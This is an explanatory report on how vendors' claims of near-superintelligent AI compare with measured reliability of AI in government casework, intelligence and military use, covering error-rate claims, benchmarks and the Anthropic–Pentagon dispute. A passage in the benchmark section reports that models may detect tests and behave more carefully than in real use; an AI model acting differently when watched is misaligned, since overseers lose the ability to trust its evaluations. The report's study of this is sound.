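# Vendor claims of near-superintelligent AI and the measured reliability of AI in high-stakes government work

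## Capability, reliability and high-stakes government work

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise intelligence, match faces, read licence plates, pick out benefit claims for investigation and prepare files for caseworkers. A mistake in this work can deprive someone of income or liberty, and in military use it can kill people. The leading developers, the companies that build AI models, describe their systems as approaching or exceeding the ability of human experts. Some vendors, the companies that sell AI products to government, are also developers, while others resell another firm's model.

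How hard a problem an AI system can solve is different from how often it gets ordinary work right, and measuring each requires a different test. People often confuse the two in public arguments about AI in government.

### The dispute

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made one side of that argument in the Guardian on 1 October 2026. They wrote that the pressing danger was "government reliance on error-prone systems" that their makers market as nearly superintelligent, not a rogue superintelligence. Their main evidence was a CNN story that US forces almost intercepted a Chinese ship because of a false report written with a chatbot. By their own account, no other major outlet had verified the story. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) quotes the central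 passages of their article.

The article makes three claims that need different evidence. One can measure whether the systems make dangerous errors in this work. It is harder to show that officials trust them because of marketing, since an agency might adopt a chatbot because it is cheap or because its staff already use one at home. No error rate could establish that unreliable chatbots are a greater danger than a future superintelligence, because that comparison depends on how likely the future danger is.

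In an interview the same day, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru also accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and other industry leaders of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to regulate themselves and so escape liability under existing law. Biddle (2026) had already complained in The Intercept's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that imaginary doomsdays were drawing attention away from a real near miss. By contrast, Futrelle (2026) argued in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that the summer's reports of AI's destructive power justified fear and aggressive regulation.

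These positions conflict less than their headlines suggest. Someone can agree with Futrelle that advanced AI is dangerous because it is powerful, and with Gebru and Bender that a navy should not rely on a chatbot to tell it what is in a ship's hold. A model that finds software flaws no human had noticed may still get a date wrong in a case file.

### What people mean by superintelligence

Researchers mostly use "superintelligence" as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes his definition as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters to them. *AI as IA* (2025) points out that Bostrom also allowed for a "domain-specific" superintelligence, which vastly outperforms people in one field and has no use outside it. Chess programs have met this looser standard for years.

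The definition of artificial superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires superhuman ability across virtually all the tasks people care about. The paper notes that any such definition must specify which tasks count and which humans the system is compared with. It describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. For artificial general intelligence, the stage before superintelligence, its standard is the median human on most cognitive tasks, but an agency considering handing over its casework needs to compare the system with a trained caseworker.

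The same paper describes the Legg-Hutter score, which formally measures intelligence as average performance across every task a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. A system can have a very high average and still perform poorly on the particular task a benefits office needs it to do.

Companies define superintelligence vaguely. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use several definitions, most of them describing a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned that superintelligence is coming soon and has written of a version "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Used this way, the word refers to something that does not exist yet. Calling a product *close* to superintelligence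 therefore sets no threshold that a buyer could test.

In US federal documents the word now has a different meaning. An executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", except in statutory documents. Giella reports that the definition is taken directly from the existing statute on AI, which covers any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by humans and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That wording includes licence-plate readers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser also had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

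California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would reserve the new one for frontier language models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". In federal contracts and inventories from late 2026, the label does not indicate how capable a system is.

### The basic terms

Suppose an immigration agency uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the officers who decide the claims. This hypothetical case is enough to define the terms.

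*Capability* is the hardest task a system can do under good conditions. For example, the model may be able to turn a clean transcript of a three-hour interview into an accurate two-page summary. *Reliability* is how consistently the system gives correct results on the agency's actual work, in the conditions of use. In this example, it is how many of this year's interviews the system summarizes correctly, including the mumbled and badly interpreted ones. One excellent summary is enough to prove the capability, but any single summary, good or bad, is weak evidence about reliability.

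We cannot safely infer that a current AI system will be reliable on easy work because it is capable of hard work, as we more or less can with people. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, cites the finding of the International AI Safety Report 2026, a large expert review, that abilities are "jagged". Leading systems excel in difficult fields but still fail at some forms of counting, at spatial reasoning and at recovering from errors in longer tasks. Xavier concludes that "benchmark excellence cannot be treated as equivalent to institutional reliability". His article presents a framework with no new data, so it does not measure the gap between capability and reliability. It does point to a way of putting both on one scale, used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which is to measure how long a task a system can sustain at a stated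 success rate. The higher the required rate, the shorter the task a system can manage.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. The agency might build one from 500 old interview transcripts, with a point for every material fact that the summary keeps. Bender (2026) argues in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that claims about capability extrapolate from finite sets of tasks, and are unsupported without a theory of how the system produces its right answers. Bender is right about the extrapolation, since 500 tidy transcripts will not show how the model handles an interview held over a bad phone line. But an agency does not need such a theory to learn a good deal about how the model handles its own cases, because it can test the model on a fair sample of them.

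*Ground truth* is the independently established correct answer used to check an output. For the asylum summaries, it is what the applicant said, according to a second interpreter who listens to the recording. The officer's decision cannot replace it, because the officer may have relied on the summary.

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as a summary that says the applicant was arrested in 2019 when nobody mentioned an arrest. Leaving out a real arrest is an error but not a hallucination, and it may do the applicant just as much harm.

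Finally, a *system error* is a wrong result from the whole arrangement of model, data, settings and staff, whichever part caused it. If the model writes an accurate summary but a clerk attaches it to the wrong person's file, and the officer refuses the claim as a result, that is a system error.

A vendor might fairly protest that this way of counting blames its product for other people's mistakes. When the question is which model to buy, the protest has force, and one would want to separate the causes. But the applicant has lost the claim either way, and it is the whole arrangement that the agency runs. Xavier insists that a government cannot shift its public responsibility onto vendors or technical subcontractors. Gebru and Bender, in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, press a matching point against developers: talk of a "rogue model" makes the product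 answer for what the company did. (The essay also doubts how new that summer's AI mathematics was. The AI proofs of the following autumn have overtaken that part, which the point about responsibility does not need.)

### What makes the work high-stakes

Plenty of government work is not high-stakes. If a chatbot garbles the minutes of a planning meeting, someone corrects them. Xavier proposes that agencies grade each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector (including justice, health, taxation and benefits) and whether an error is reversible. Reversibility seems the most useful of these criteria, since even sensitive sectors such as justice and taxation include many harmless clerical jobs. A strike on the wrong vehicle cannot be reversed, and some other errors can be only partly reversed. Police can release a man they arrested by mistake, and an agency can repay a benefit it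 wrongly stopped, but the man has still spent nights in a cell and the claimant may already have lost their flat over unpaid rent.

People subject to government decisions also cannot go elsewhere. A claimant has one benefits agency and a suspect has one police force. They therefore lack a remedy that a shop's customers have, and the agency cannot learn of its errors by seeing people leave. It hears mostly from those who appeal, and someone with a good case may lack the time, money or knowledge to appeal.

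Even a 1% error rate produces ten thousand wrong results a year at an agency that handles a million cases. Those errors may also fall mostly on one kind of person, because a single model can repeat one mistake in every file that shares an unusual feature, whereas a hundred caseworkers will tend to make different mistakes.

The worst difficulty in measuring reliability, though, is that the correct answer often stays hidden. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, and a programmer can run code to see whether it works. But an intelligence analyst may never learn whether a report about a foreign cargo was true, and any answer is probably secret. A benefits appeal can take months. In some cases there is never an answer. If a judge detains a defendant as a flight risk, nobody can observe whether he would have come to court. So an agency can run a system for years without anyone knowing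 its error rate, and a lack of known errors is weak evidence that the system works.

### Three kinds of system

In an encyclopedia article, Bender complains that the phrase "artificial intelligence" covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, translation software, face matching and language models. She regards this grouping as part of the sales pitch because it suggests that one flexible technology does all these things, whereas she writes that they are separate systems built for separate purposes. Her warning is sound for the range of things that governments buy, but it is too strong for language models, since a single model now translates, summarises, writes code and answers questions.

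Developers train a *general language model* on very large amounts of text, and it produces text in reply to almost any request. Officials use such models to summarise documents, draft reports and answer the public's questions. Their typical errors are hallucinations and omissions. Because a model usually picks each word partly at random, the same request can produce a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next.

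A *single-purpose recognition tool* does one job. A camera system reads number plates and compares them with a list of wanted vehicles. Face-matching software returns the stored photographs that most resemble a new one, and a network of microphones detects bangs that sound like gunfire. These tools raise false alerts or miss real events. Sometimes the ground truth is easy to get, as when an officer reads the plate on the car, but it is harder to get for gunshots because an empty street does not prove that nobody fired.

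A *risk-scoring model* uses records of past cases to estimate how likely it is that, for example, a claim is fraudulent or a defendant will miss a court date. If the model puts a claimant's chance of fraud at 30 per cent and the claimant turns out to be honest, the score was not necessarily wrong, because about seventy of every hundred people with that score should be honest. Mistakes happen when an office treats everybody above some score as a suspect, and the number of mistakes depends on where officials set the cut-off.

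A result for one kind of system does not carry over to another. Neither a good audit of a plate reader nor a scandal over fraud scores shows whether a chatbot can be trusted with an intelligence report. Vendors talk of superintelligence only when selling general language models; sellers of plate readers and fraud scores make more modest claims, usually about accuracy. Evidence about those older tools therefore cannot refute a developer's claims about its latest model. It is still useful because agencies have used the older tools for much longer, and auditors have had time to see what goes wrong when agencies use tools sold on an accuracy figure to make decisions about people.

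This section compares the claims with the record. It starts with what developers, vendors and officials have said, then covers benchmarks and repeated-run tests, the method for calculating an error rate in the field, and finally audits of deployed systems, trials with officials and reported failures. How governments should buy and supervise these systems depends on all of this.

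## What developers, vendors and officials claim

The people who build, sell and buy AI systems make four kinds of claim about them. Executives forecast what future systems will do, and developers describe what a model can do at release. Vendors give accuracy figures for the products they sell to agencies, which are the only claims of the four about reliability. Officials report how many of their staff use AI, usually as proof that it was worth buying.

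### Forecasts about future systems

Superintelligence comes up mostly in forecasts. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, said on 21 January 2025 that artificial general intelligence was "coming very, very soon" and that superintelligence would follow (quoted in Hanna and Bender, 2025, *The Myth of AGI*). He was speaking at President Trump's press conference announcing Stargate, a plan to invest in AI infrastructure. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". A month later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the phrase "powerful AI", which he described in October 2024 as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could arrive as early as 2026.

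In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs for mathematical problems, some of which had been open for decades, and the results make these forecasts look less far-fetched. But checking today's case files for errors cannot confirm or refute a forecast about future systems.

Hanna and Bender object that the terms are too vague to mean anything. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", while Zuckerberg has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". Hanna and Bender believe the vagueness helps executives collect investment and public money without having to answer for the results. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether the whole storyline is a marketing scheme. It could be one and still be right, since an executive can both believe a forecast and profit from it.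 A government buyer cannot treat these forecasts as warranties, because none of these men promised that a product on sale would do any particular piece of work correctly.

### Claims about current models

In 2025, developers often compared the models they released to people with doctorates. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, Altman said that using it was like talking to a "PhD-level expert" on any topic. Elon Musk had gone further in July, when he called Grok 4, from his company xAI, "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". He was referring to academic questions, and added that the model might at times lack common sense.

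Developers have since replaced both models with stronger ones. The comparison to people with doctorates was a claim about capability, and it may well have been fair for exam questions. But a listener may also take it as a promise that the models do easy work reliably, as people with doctorates usually do, and that does not follow from answering exam questions well.

The Council on Foreign Relations article *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) describes vendors who marketed language models to the military as able to immediately replace human analysts in sensitive work that combines intelligence from several sources, and to do that work faster and more faithfully. The article doesn't name the companies or products, so nobody can check the claims, and it is hard to know how common they were.

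The same researchers are just as critical of some alarming results. Several studies had found that off-the-shelf language models escalate unpredictably in simulated crises, often to nuclear war. In their own study, the researchers found that adding a simple instruction such as "be cautious" significantly reduced the escalation. This also limits what vendors can claim from accuracy figures, because if one line of instructions can change a model's behaviour that much, a figure is informative only about the configuration tested.

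### Primer's error rate

Vendors often give accuracy figures for recognition tools, as Flock Safety does for its number-plate cameras, but less often for language models. Primer Technologies, which sells document search and summary software to US defence and intelligence agencies, published several in 2024. Its chief executive, Sean Moriarty, told Military Times that many AI platforms hallucinate 10% of the time and that Primer had cut the rate to 0.3%. In a press release that October, Primer (2024) also claimed to catch over 99% of errors before they reached users. The figures are two years old, and Primer's product sheet, *RAG-Verification*, links the 0.3% rate to GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since surpassed. But Primer explained its method in unusual detail, so readers can work out what the 0.3% covers.

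The software starts with *retrieval-augmented generation*. It searches the agency's own documents for relevant passages and instructs a language model to answer only from those. That helps a good deal, but the model still garbles what it has retrieved. Bohannon, in *Introducing RAG-Verification*, a paper that Primer's vice president of data science wrote for the Army, put the remaining error rate at 5% to 10%, depending on the data and the questions. Primer therefore added a fact-checking stage:

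1. The software splits the answer into separate factual claims.
2. A language model receives each claim along with the sources cited for it, and gives a yes or no verdict on whether they support it, with an explanation.
3. If the verdict is no, the model rewrites the offending sentence and the whole answer goes through the check again. Most errors needed one rewrite, and the worst case Bohannon had seen needed six.

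An "error" here is a claim that the cited source does not support. Bohannon acknowledges that the aim is not to establish "capital-T Truth". Moriarty gave Military Times the example of a model reporting that an adversary has five times its actual number of aircraft carriers. Primer's check should catch the false number if the model made it up, but would pass it if it came from a bad report in the agency's files. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes this as a general limit of the design, which cannot correct a claim when the truth is missing from the documents. It also lists a failure in which the system attaches irrelevant evidence to a claim because the format requires a citation. Checking the claims in a summary also does not reveal what the summary left out.

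In another respect, Primer's definition is stricter than most people's. It also counts what Primer calls "soft fails", where the model adds something true that the source does not state explicitly, such as the fact that the FSB is Russia's security service. Some of the original 10% may therefore have been harmless.

Telling the harmless cases from the others takes knowledge of the subject. Primer's *Hard vs. soft RAG fails* (2024) gives as its harmless example a sentence that identifies the SBS as Ukraine's special forces. The post describes this inference as correct, but the SBS is Britain's Special Boat Service. The mistake may be deliberate, since according to a footnote the post contains a factual inconsistency planted for readers to spot, but an analyst reading a real summary would have no such warning.

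Primer's figures also changed from one publication to the next. The earliest comes from a July 2024 blog post that answered a government customer's question about how Primer prevents hallucinations (Primer, 2024). The last column below shows how many errors would remain in 1,000 answers that began with 100 errors, or with 90 for the product sheet.

| Date | Source | Claimed result | Errors left |
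|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Primer, blog post | About 95% of inaccuracies corrected on the first attempt | 5 |
| September 2024 | Primer, blog post | Hallucination rate cut in half | 50 |
| October 2024 | Primer, press release | Over 99% of errors caught | Under 1 |
| October 2024 | Military Times, interview | Rate cut from 10% to 0.3% | 3 |
| Undated | Primer, product sheet | Rate cut from 9% to 0.3% | 3 |
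| Undated | Bohannon, Army paper | Rate cut from 10% to 0.1% | 1 |

Different software versions or test documents might explain the spread. But the two October claims are hard to reconcile. A drop from 10% to 0.3% removes 97% of errors, which leaves about three times as many as a 99% reduction would.

None of these publications identifies the test documents or gives the number of answers checked. At a true rate of 0.3%, a test of 1,000 answers would find three errors on average, but could easily find one or six by chance. It is also unclear whether the 0.3% is a share of answers or of individual claims. If it is a share of claims, about 6% of summaries with 20 claims each would contain an error, assuming errors are independent.

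Primer measured the error rate itself, using a language model as the checker. Errors that the model can't detect are left out of the rate unless a person looks for them. Primer also built a hand-curated test set of errors, which is good practice, but it measures how well the checker finds the kinds of errors that people thought to include.

Nobody outside Primer appears to have repeated the measurement. Primer's *RAG-V* (2024) promised a research paper on the method, but none seems to have followed. Outside researchers did test a similar claim about legal research software. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in one of the company's products. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) found that leading legal tools, including that one, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The result does not refute Primer's 0.3% figure, because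 the legal tools had no connection with Primer's and, as the researchers note, companies may define hallucination differently from everyone else. It is still a good reason to want an outside test before believing the figure.

Primer has since added an editor's note to its press release, saying that it now emphasises transparency and traceability rather than specific percentages. The change may be reasonable, since a single percentage goes out of date as models and documents change, and a summary that an analyst can trace to its sources is useful whatever the error rate. But it also leaves buyers with less to hold the company to. Primer gave better advice in August 2024, when it recommended that buyers run the tests on their own data, against known truths.

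### The limits that developers state

Developers also say what their products should not do. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, dated 26 February 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

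In the same statement, Amodei says Anthropic's model, Claude, is "extensively deployed" in national security agencies for mission-critical work, including intelligence analysis and operational planning. The two positions are compatible, because an analyst can check a summary before anyone acts on it, while no one can check the decision of a weapon that fires without human involvement. But Amodei gave no error rate for either use, so readers cannot tell by what margin intelligence analysis meets his standard for safety.

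In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the limits Anthropic had written into its contracts. Customers agree not to use Claude for certain applications for which it "has not been developed or is not ready". The military's version of the policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic based the surveillance limit mainly on democratic values, but it also raised the reliability concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the military used the model.

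Ordinary terms of service contain similar warnings. In its December 2024 terms for individual users, OpenAI told people not to rely on its output as a sole source of truth. It also barred them from using output about a person to make decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, such as decisions about housing or insurance. Benefits offices make decisions of this kind, but government agencies generally buy under other terms, so the clause would not bind them.

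The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to the undisputed account in Lin's order, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. After Amodei's statement, the under secretary Emil Michael called him "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). The department had also said publicly that it did not intend to remove humans from targeting decisions. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that the military "needs full access" to any Anthropic model in its sensitive systems (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced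 AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

These replies are about who should decide how the military uses AI. None contradicts Amodei's judgement that the systems are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Hegseth and Amodei could both have been right, because Hegseth was praising what Claude can do at its best and Amodei was worried about how often it goes wrong.

Amodei's admission deserves more trust than a sales claim because it put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk, but it is still one company's judgement of its own model. Rival companies' acceptance of looser terms does not show that their models are more reliable. Nolan reported that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to let their models be used for all lawful purposes, but also that Altman had told his staff OpenAI would push for the same two limits as Anthropic.

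On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Courts have since issued conflicting rulings. Judge Lin ruled on 27 August that the broad measures against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless" and retaliated against it for criticizing the government. The government had already conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

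On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in a case about a separate designation under a different statute (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The litigation is about the government's power to exclude a supplier, so it is unlikely to settle how reliable Claude is.

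### Adoption as proof of value

In June 2026 Michael announced that 1.5 million Pentagon personnel were using commercial AI tools, up from 80,000 in December 2025, a rise of 1,775%. The percentage is so large mainly because the starting number was so small. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, pointed out that more than half of the department's 3.5 million people were still not using the tools.

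Staff may adopt a tool because it is good, but also because their superiors want them to. War on the Rocks reported that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy required the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. Orders like these would have raised usage whether or not the work improved.

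Officials offer only anecdotes as evidence that the work improved. Michael said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. The saving may well be real, since language models are well suited to drafting from supplied papers. But it is unclear whether the five hours include checking the draft against those papers, which might take up much of the time saved. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, recalled a short-staffed team telling him that its AI-generated report was "the best report we've written in the past five years". The team was judging its own work, however, and Glassman did not identify the report.

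Another weakness of AI project counts is that they combine very different uses. Rogelberg reported that federal agencies had disclosed more than 3,600 active or planned uses of AI in 2025, 70% more than the year before. One was a system under development at the Bureau of Prisons to assess new inmates' "potential for misconduct" and assign their security levels. That system counts as one use, as would a tool for tidying up minutes, and agencies are supposed to call both "Super Intelligence" under the executive order of September 2026.

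### Whether anyone sold near-superintelligence to government

Gebru and Bender wrote that the makers of these error-prone systems market them as nearly superintelligent. Taken literally, the claims quoted here do not support this. Son, Altman and Zuckerberg were talking about systems that did not exist yet. Primer promised accurate summaries, and Amodei told his largest kind of customer that his product was not good enough for one of the jobs that customer might want done. Musk probably came closest. He boasted about Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, five days before the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million. But he was addressing the public, and "better than PhD level" on academic questions is a claim to expertise rather than superintelligence. The customer, not a vendor, applied that word to products already in government use, in the September order.

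A weaker version of the premise, that talk about future systems makes buyers expect too much of present ones, is easier to defend. The same executives who forecast superintelligence also sell today's models, often under the same brand, and Son made his forecast at a presidential press conference. Bender traces the habit to the field's origin. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, and in her account he needed a name that would cover a diverse set of problems and appeal to a funder. The Pentagon's 30-day rule seems to reflect the same confusion, since it makes a model's newness a reason to adopt it before anyone has had much time to try it on military work.

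There is also decent evidence that officials don't see AI as nearly all-knowing. Hegseth heard Anthropic's doubts in person and called them understandable. Primer's government customer asked how the company prevents hallucinations, which suggests the customer expected the system to make mistakes. Michael was enthusiastic, but his boasts were about paperwork.

On balance, the senior people who buy these systems seem to know that the products fall well short of the forecasts. It is less clear whether they know how often the products fail, because few of the claims include an error rate. The official who negotiates the terms is also rarely the analyst who uses the chatbot. Michael's figures show that there are now a great many such users, but not what they believe about the answers they get.

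## What benchmarks and repeated tests show

Developers rarely publish error rates for government work, but they publish benchmark scores with almost every new model. Those scores and a series of mathematical results in 2026 are the best evidence for the claim that current systems match or exceed human experts.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that half the terms of the determinant have minus signs. There are quick methods for calculating the determinant, but the proof shows that, over ordinary numbers, no quick method of adding and multiplying exists for the permanent, because the number of steps must grow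 faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Linford (2026) notes in *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* that a Claude model wrote the proof and that Anthropic posted it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face*, Claude Fable had already resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939.

No model could have copied these proofs from its training data, since nobody had written them. But a proof checker also lets an unreliable model produce a reliable result. Suppose a model finds a correct proof on only 1% of its attempts. In 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. The checker rejects the failures, so nobody has to read them. The finished proof is as trustworthy as the checker, however often the model failed.

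An analyst who asks a chatbot what is in a ship's hold has no such checker. If she asks 500 times and gets four different answers, she learns that the model is uncertain, but she still needs another source to find out which answer is right. A computer can check some government work, such as the arithmetic of a benefit payment or whether a quoted sentence appears in the file. But officials have to judge from the evidence whether two people who share a flat live together as a couple, which can determine what they are entitled to. Usually, another official checks that judgement by making it again.

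So the proofs are very strong evidence of capability but much weaker evidence about work that no computer can check. They are still some evidence about such work, because a model that can keep a long argument straight is probably better at reading a long file, though it is hard to say how much better. AGI Friday complains that, weeks after the Jacobian result, Fable failed an easy question that Google's Gemini answered correctly, and that OpenAI's Sol answered it correctly in only some trials. That is one blogger testing one question, but other people have tested the same thing more carefully.

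### How a benchmark score comes about

To make a benchmark, somebody collects tasks and writes the correct answers or a marking scheme. A tester then connects the model to any tools it is allowed to use, runs it on the tasks and marks the output. The published score is usually the average mark. Each of these steps can make the score differ from the results an agency would get on its own cases.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, that benchmarks are often limited to work that is easy to grade. Some also exclude government work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 professional tasks that deliberately omits government and real estate, because they wanted to track the fields where the most advanced models will matter most. That choice suits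 their purpose, but an agency that used their ranking to pick a casework chatbot would be relying on scores from fields such as chip design and quantitative trading.

A model's reliability depends on a task's difficulty as much as its subject. Epoch AI had models play the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the base difficulty and 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. A developer could truthfully use the first result to advertise the model as nearly perfect at the game, even though it is far below the experts at the hardest difficulty.

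A model may also have seen the test questions, or close copies of them, during training. Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, checked for this with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor wrote new tasks of the same type, kept them private, and compared each model's scores on the private and public tasks.

| Model | Public tasks | New private tasks | Drop in points |
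|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Familiarity with the public tasks would explain both the drop and the change of order. It need not involve cheating, and Hong and colleagues compare it to a school that teaches its students to the SAT. The new tasks may instead be harder, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that free public benchmarks mislead. But harder tasks alone would not obviously move Fable 5 from last of these five on the public tasks to first on the new ones.

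Epoch AI tried to rule out the same problem with *Slay the Spire*, a game that is nearly a decade old and widely discussed online, by also having the models play its sequel, released in 2026. Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's, but the researchers concluded that prior knowledge could not fully explain the results. Government agencies are unusually well placed to run this kind of check because their case files are confidential and models are unlikely to have trained on them.

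Scores also depend on how testers set the model up. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI products, examined a chart that OpenAI published at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. On a test of interactive reasoning, Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The chart compared this with older models' scores under less favourable conditions. MindStudio thinks using the adapter is fair if the product that customers buy works the same way, which seems right. But readers of the chart cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the set-up.

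Scores also depend on how the work is marked. The Decoder reported on a benchmark of 91 knowledge-work tasks on which Claude Fable 5 beat every other model but fully solved only 3% of the tasks. The same work looks far better under a marking scheme that gives credit for each requirement. According to the report, weaker models miss relevant files or produce something unusable, while stronger ones "fail more quietly", meeting the obvious requirements but missing details that emerge only from reading several sources together. Combining sources is most of what an intelligence analyst does, and an official is less likely to catch a missing detail than an unusable document.

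A benchmark's answer key can be wrong. Epoch AI has begun auditing other people's benchmarks, an initiative Stewart (2026) introduced in *The Epoch Brief* on 8 October. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart had reported on eight more. One passed, three were flawed, and four came with too little information to judge. This is a poor result, though the sample is small and may not be representative.

Developers sometimes count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds half the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. This method is fair for mathematics and some programming, because a checker can pick out the successful attempt. It would be misleading for an asylum summary, since the office would have no automatic way to tell which of the five summaries was the good one.

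Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. Current models quite often mention this in their written reasoning. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, its score will be too high, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars once had cleaner exhausts in the laboratory than on the road. This probably matters more for tests of honesty or rule-following than for tests of arithmetic, where extra care does not help a model that lacks the skill. The best protection is to make test cases look like ordinary work, which again is easier for an agency with real files.

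### Benchmarks for public-sector work

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, asked whether any existing benchmark was suited to government at all. They looked at benchmarks for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks of several steps with some independence. From seven theories of public administration and automation they derived what such a benchmark should do:

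- test connected tasks, where a later step depends on the result of an earlier one;
- use realistic tasks, in the proportions in which they occur in the job;
- cover work that public bodies do, or work under the same legal requirements;
- report what the system costs to run;
- report fairness, meaning how results differ between groups of people.

The researchers then searched the literature for papers on benchmarks and agents and found about 1,300. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled each paper against the criteria. To check the labels, they marked 54 papers themselves, with two people per paper, and refined the instructions over three rounds.

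No benchmark met all the criteria. Most papers (77.6%) reported neither cost nor fairness. About a fifth reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one reported both. Only eight benchmarks tested connected tasks specific to the public sector. These covered court administration, climate finance, logistics and security, so none of them tested the work of an office that handles benefits or immigration claims.

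The labelling was inaccurate in places. On the 54 papers, the model labelled 27.3% as testing connected tasks, compared with 8.8% for the human markers. The researchers argue that this makes their conclusion safer, since the model overcounted and still found no benchmark that qualified. But the model undercounted papers relevant to the public sector, labelling 15.2% of the sample that way compared with the human markers' 23.5%, so it may well have missed some suitable benchmarks. A missed benchmark would overturn the result only if it also reported both cost and fairness, which hardly any paper does.

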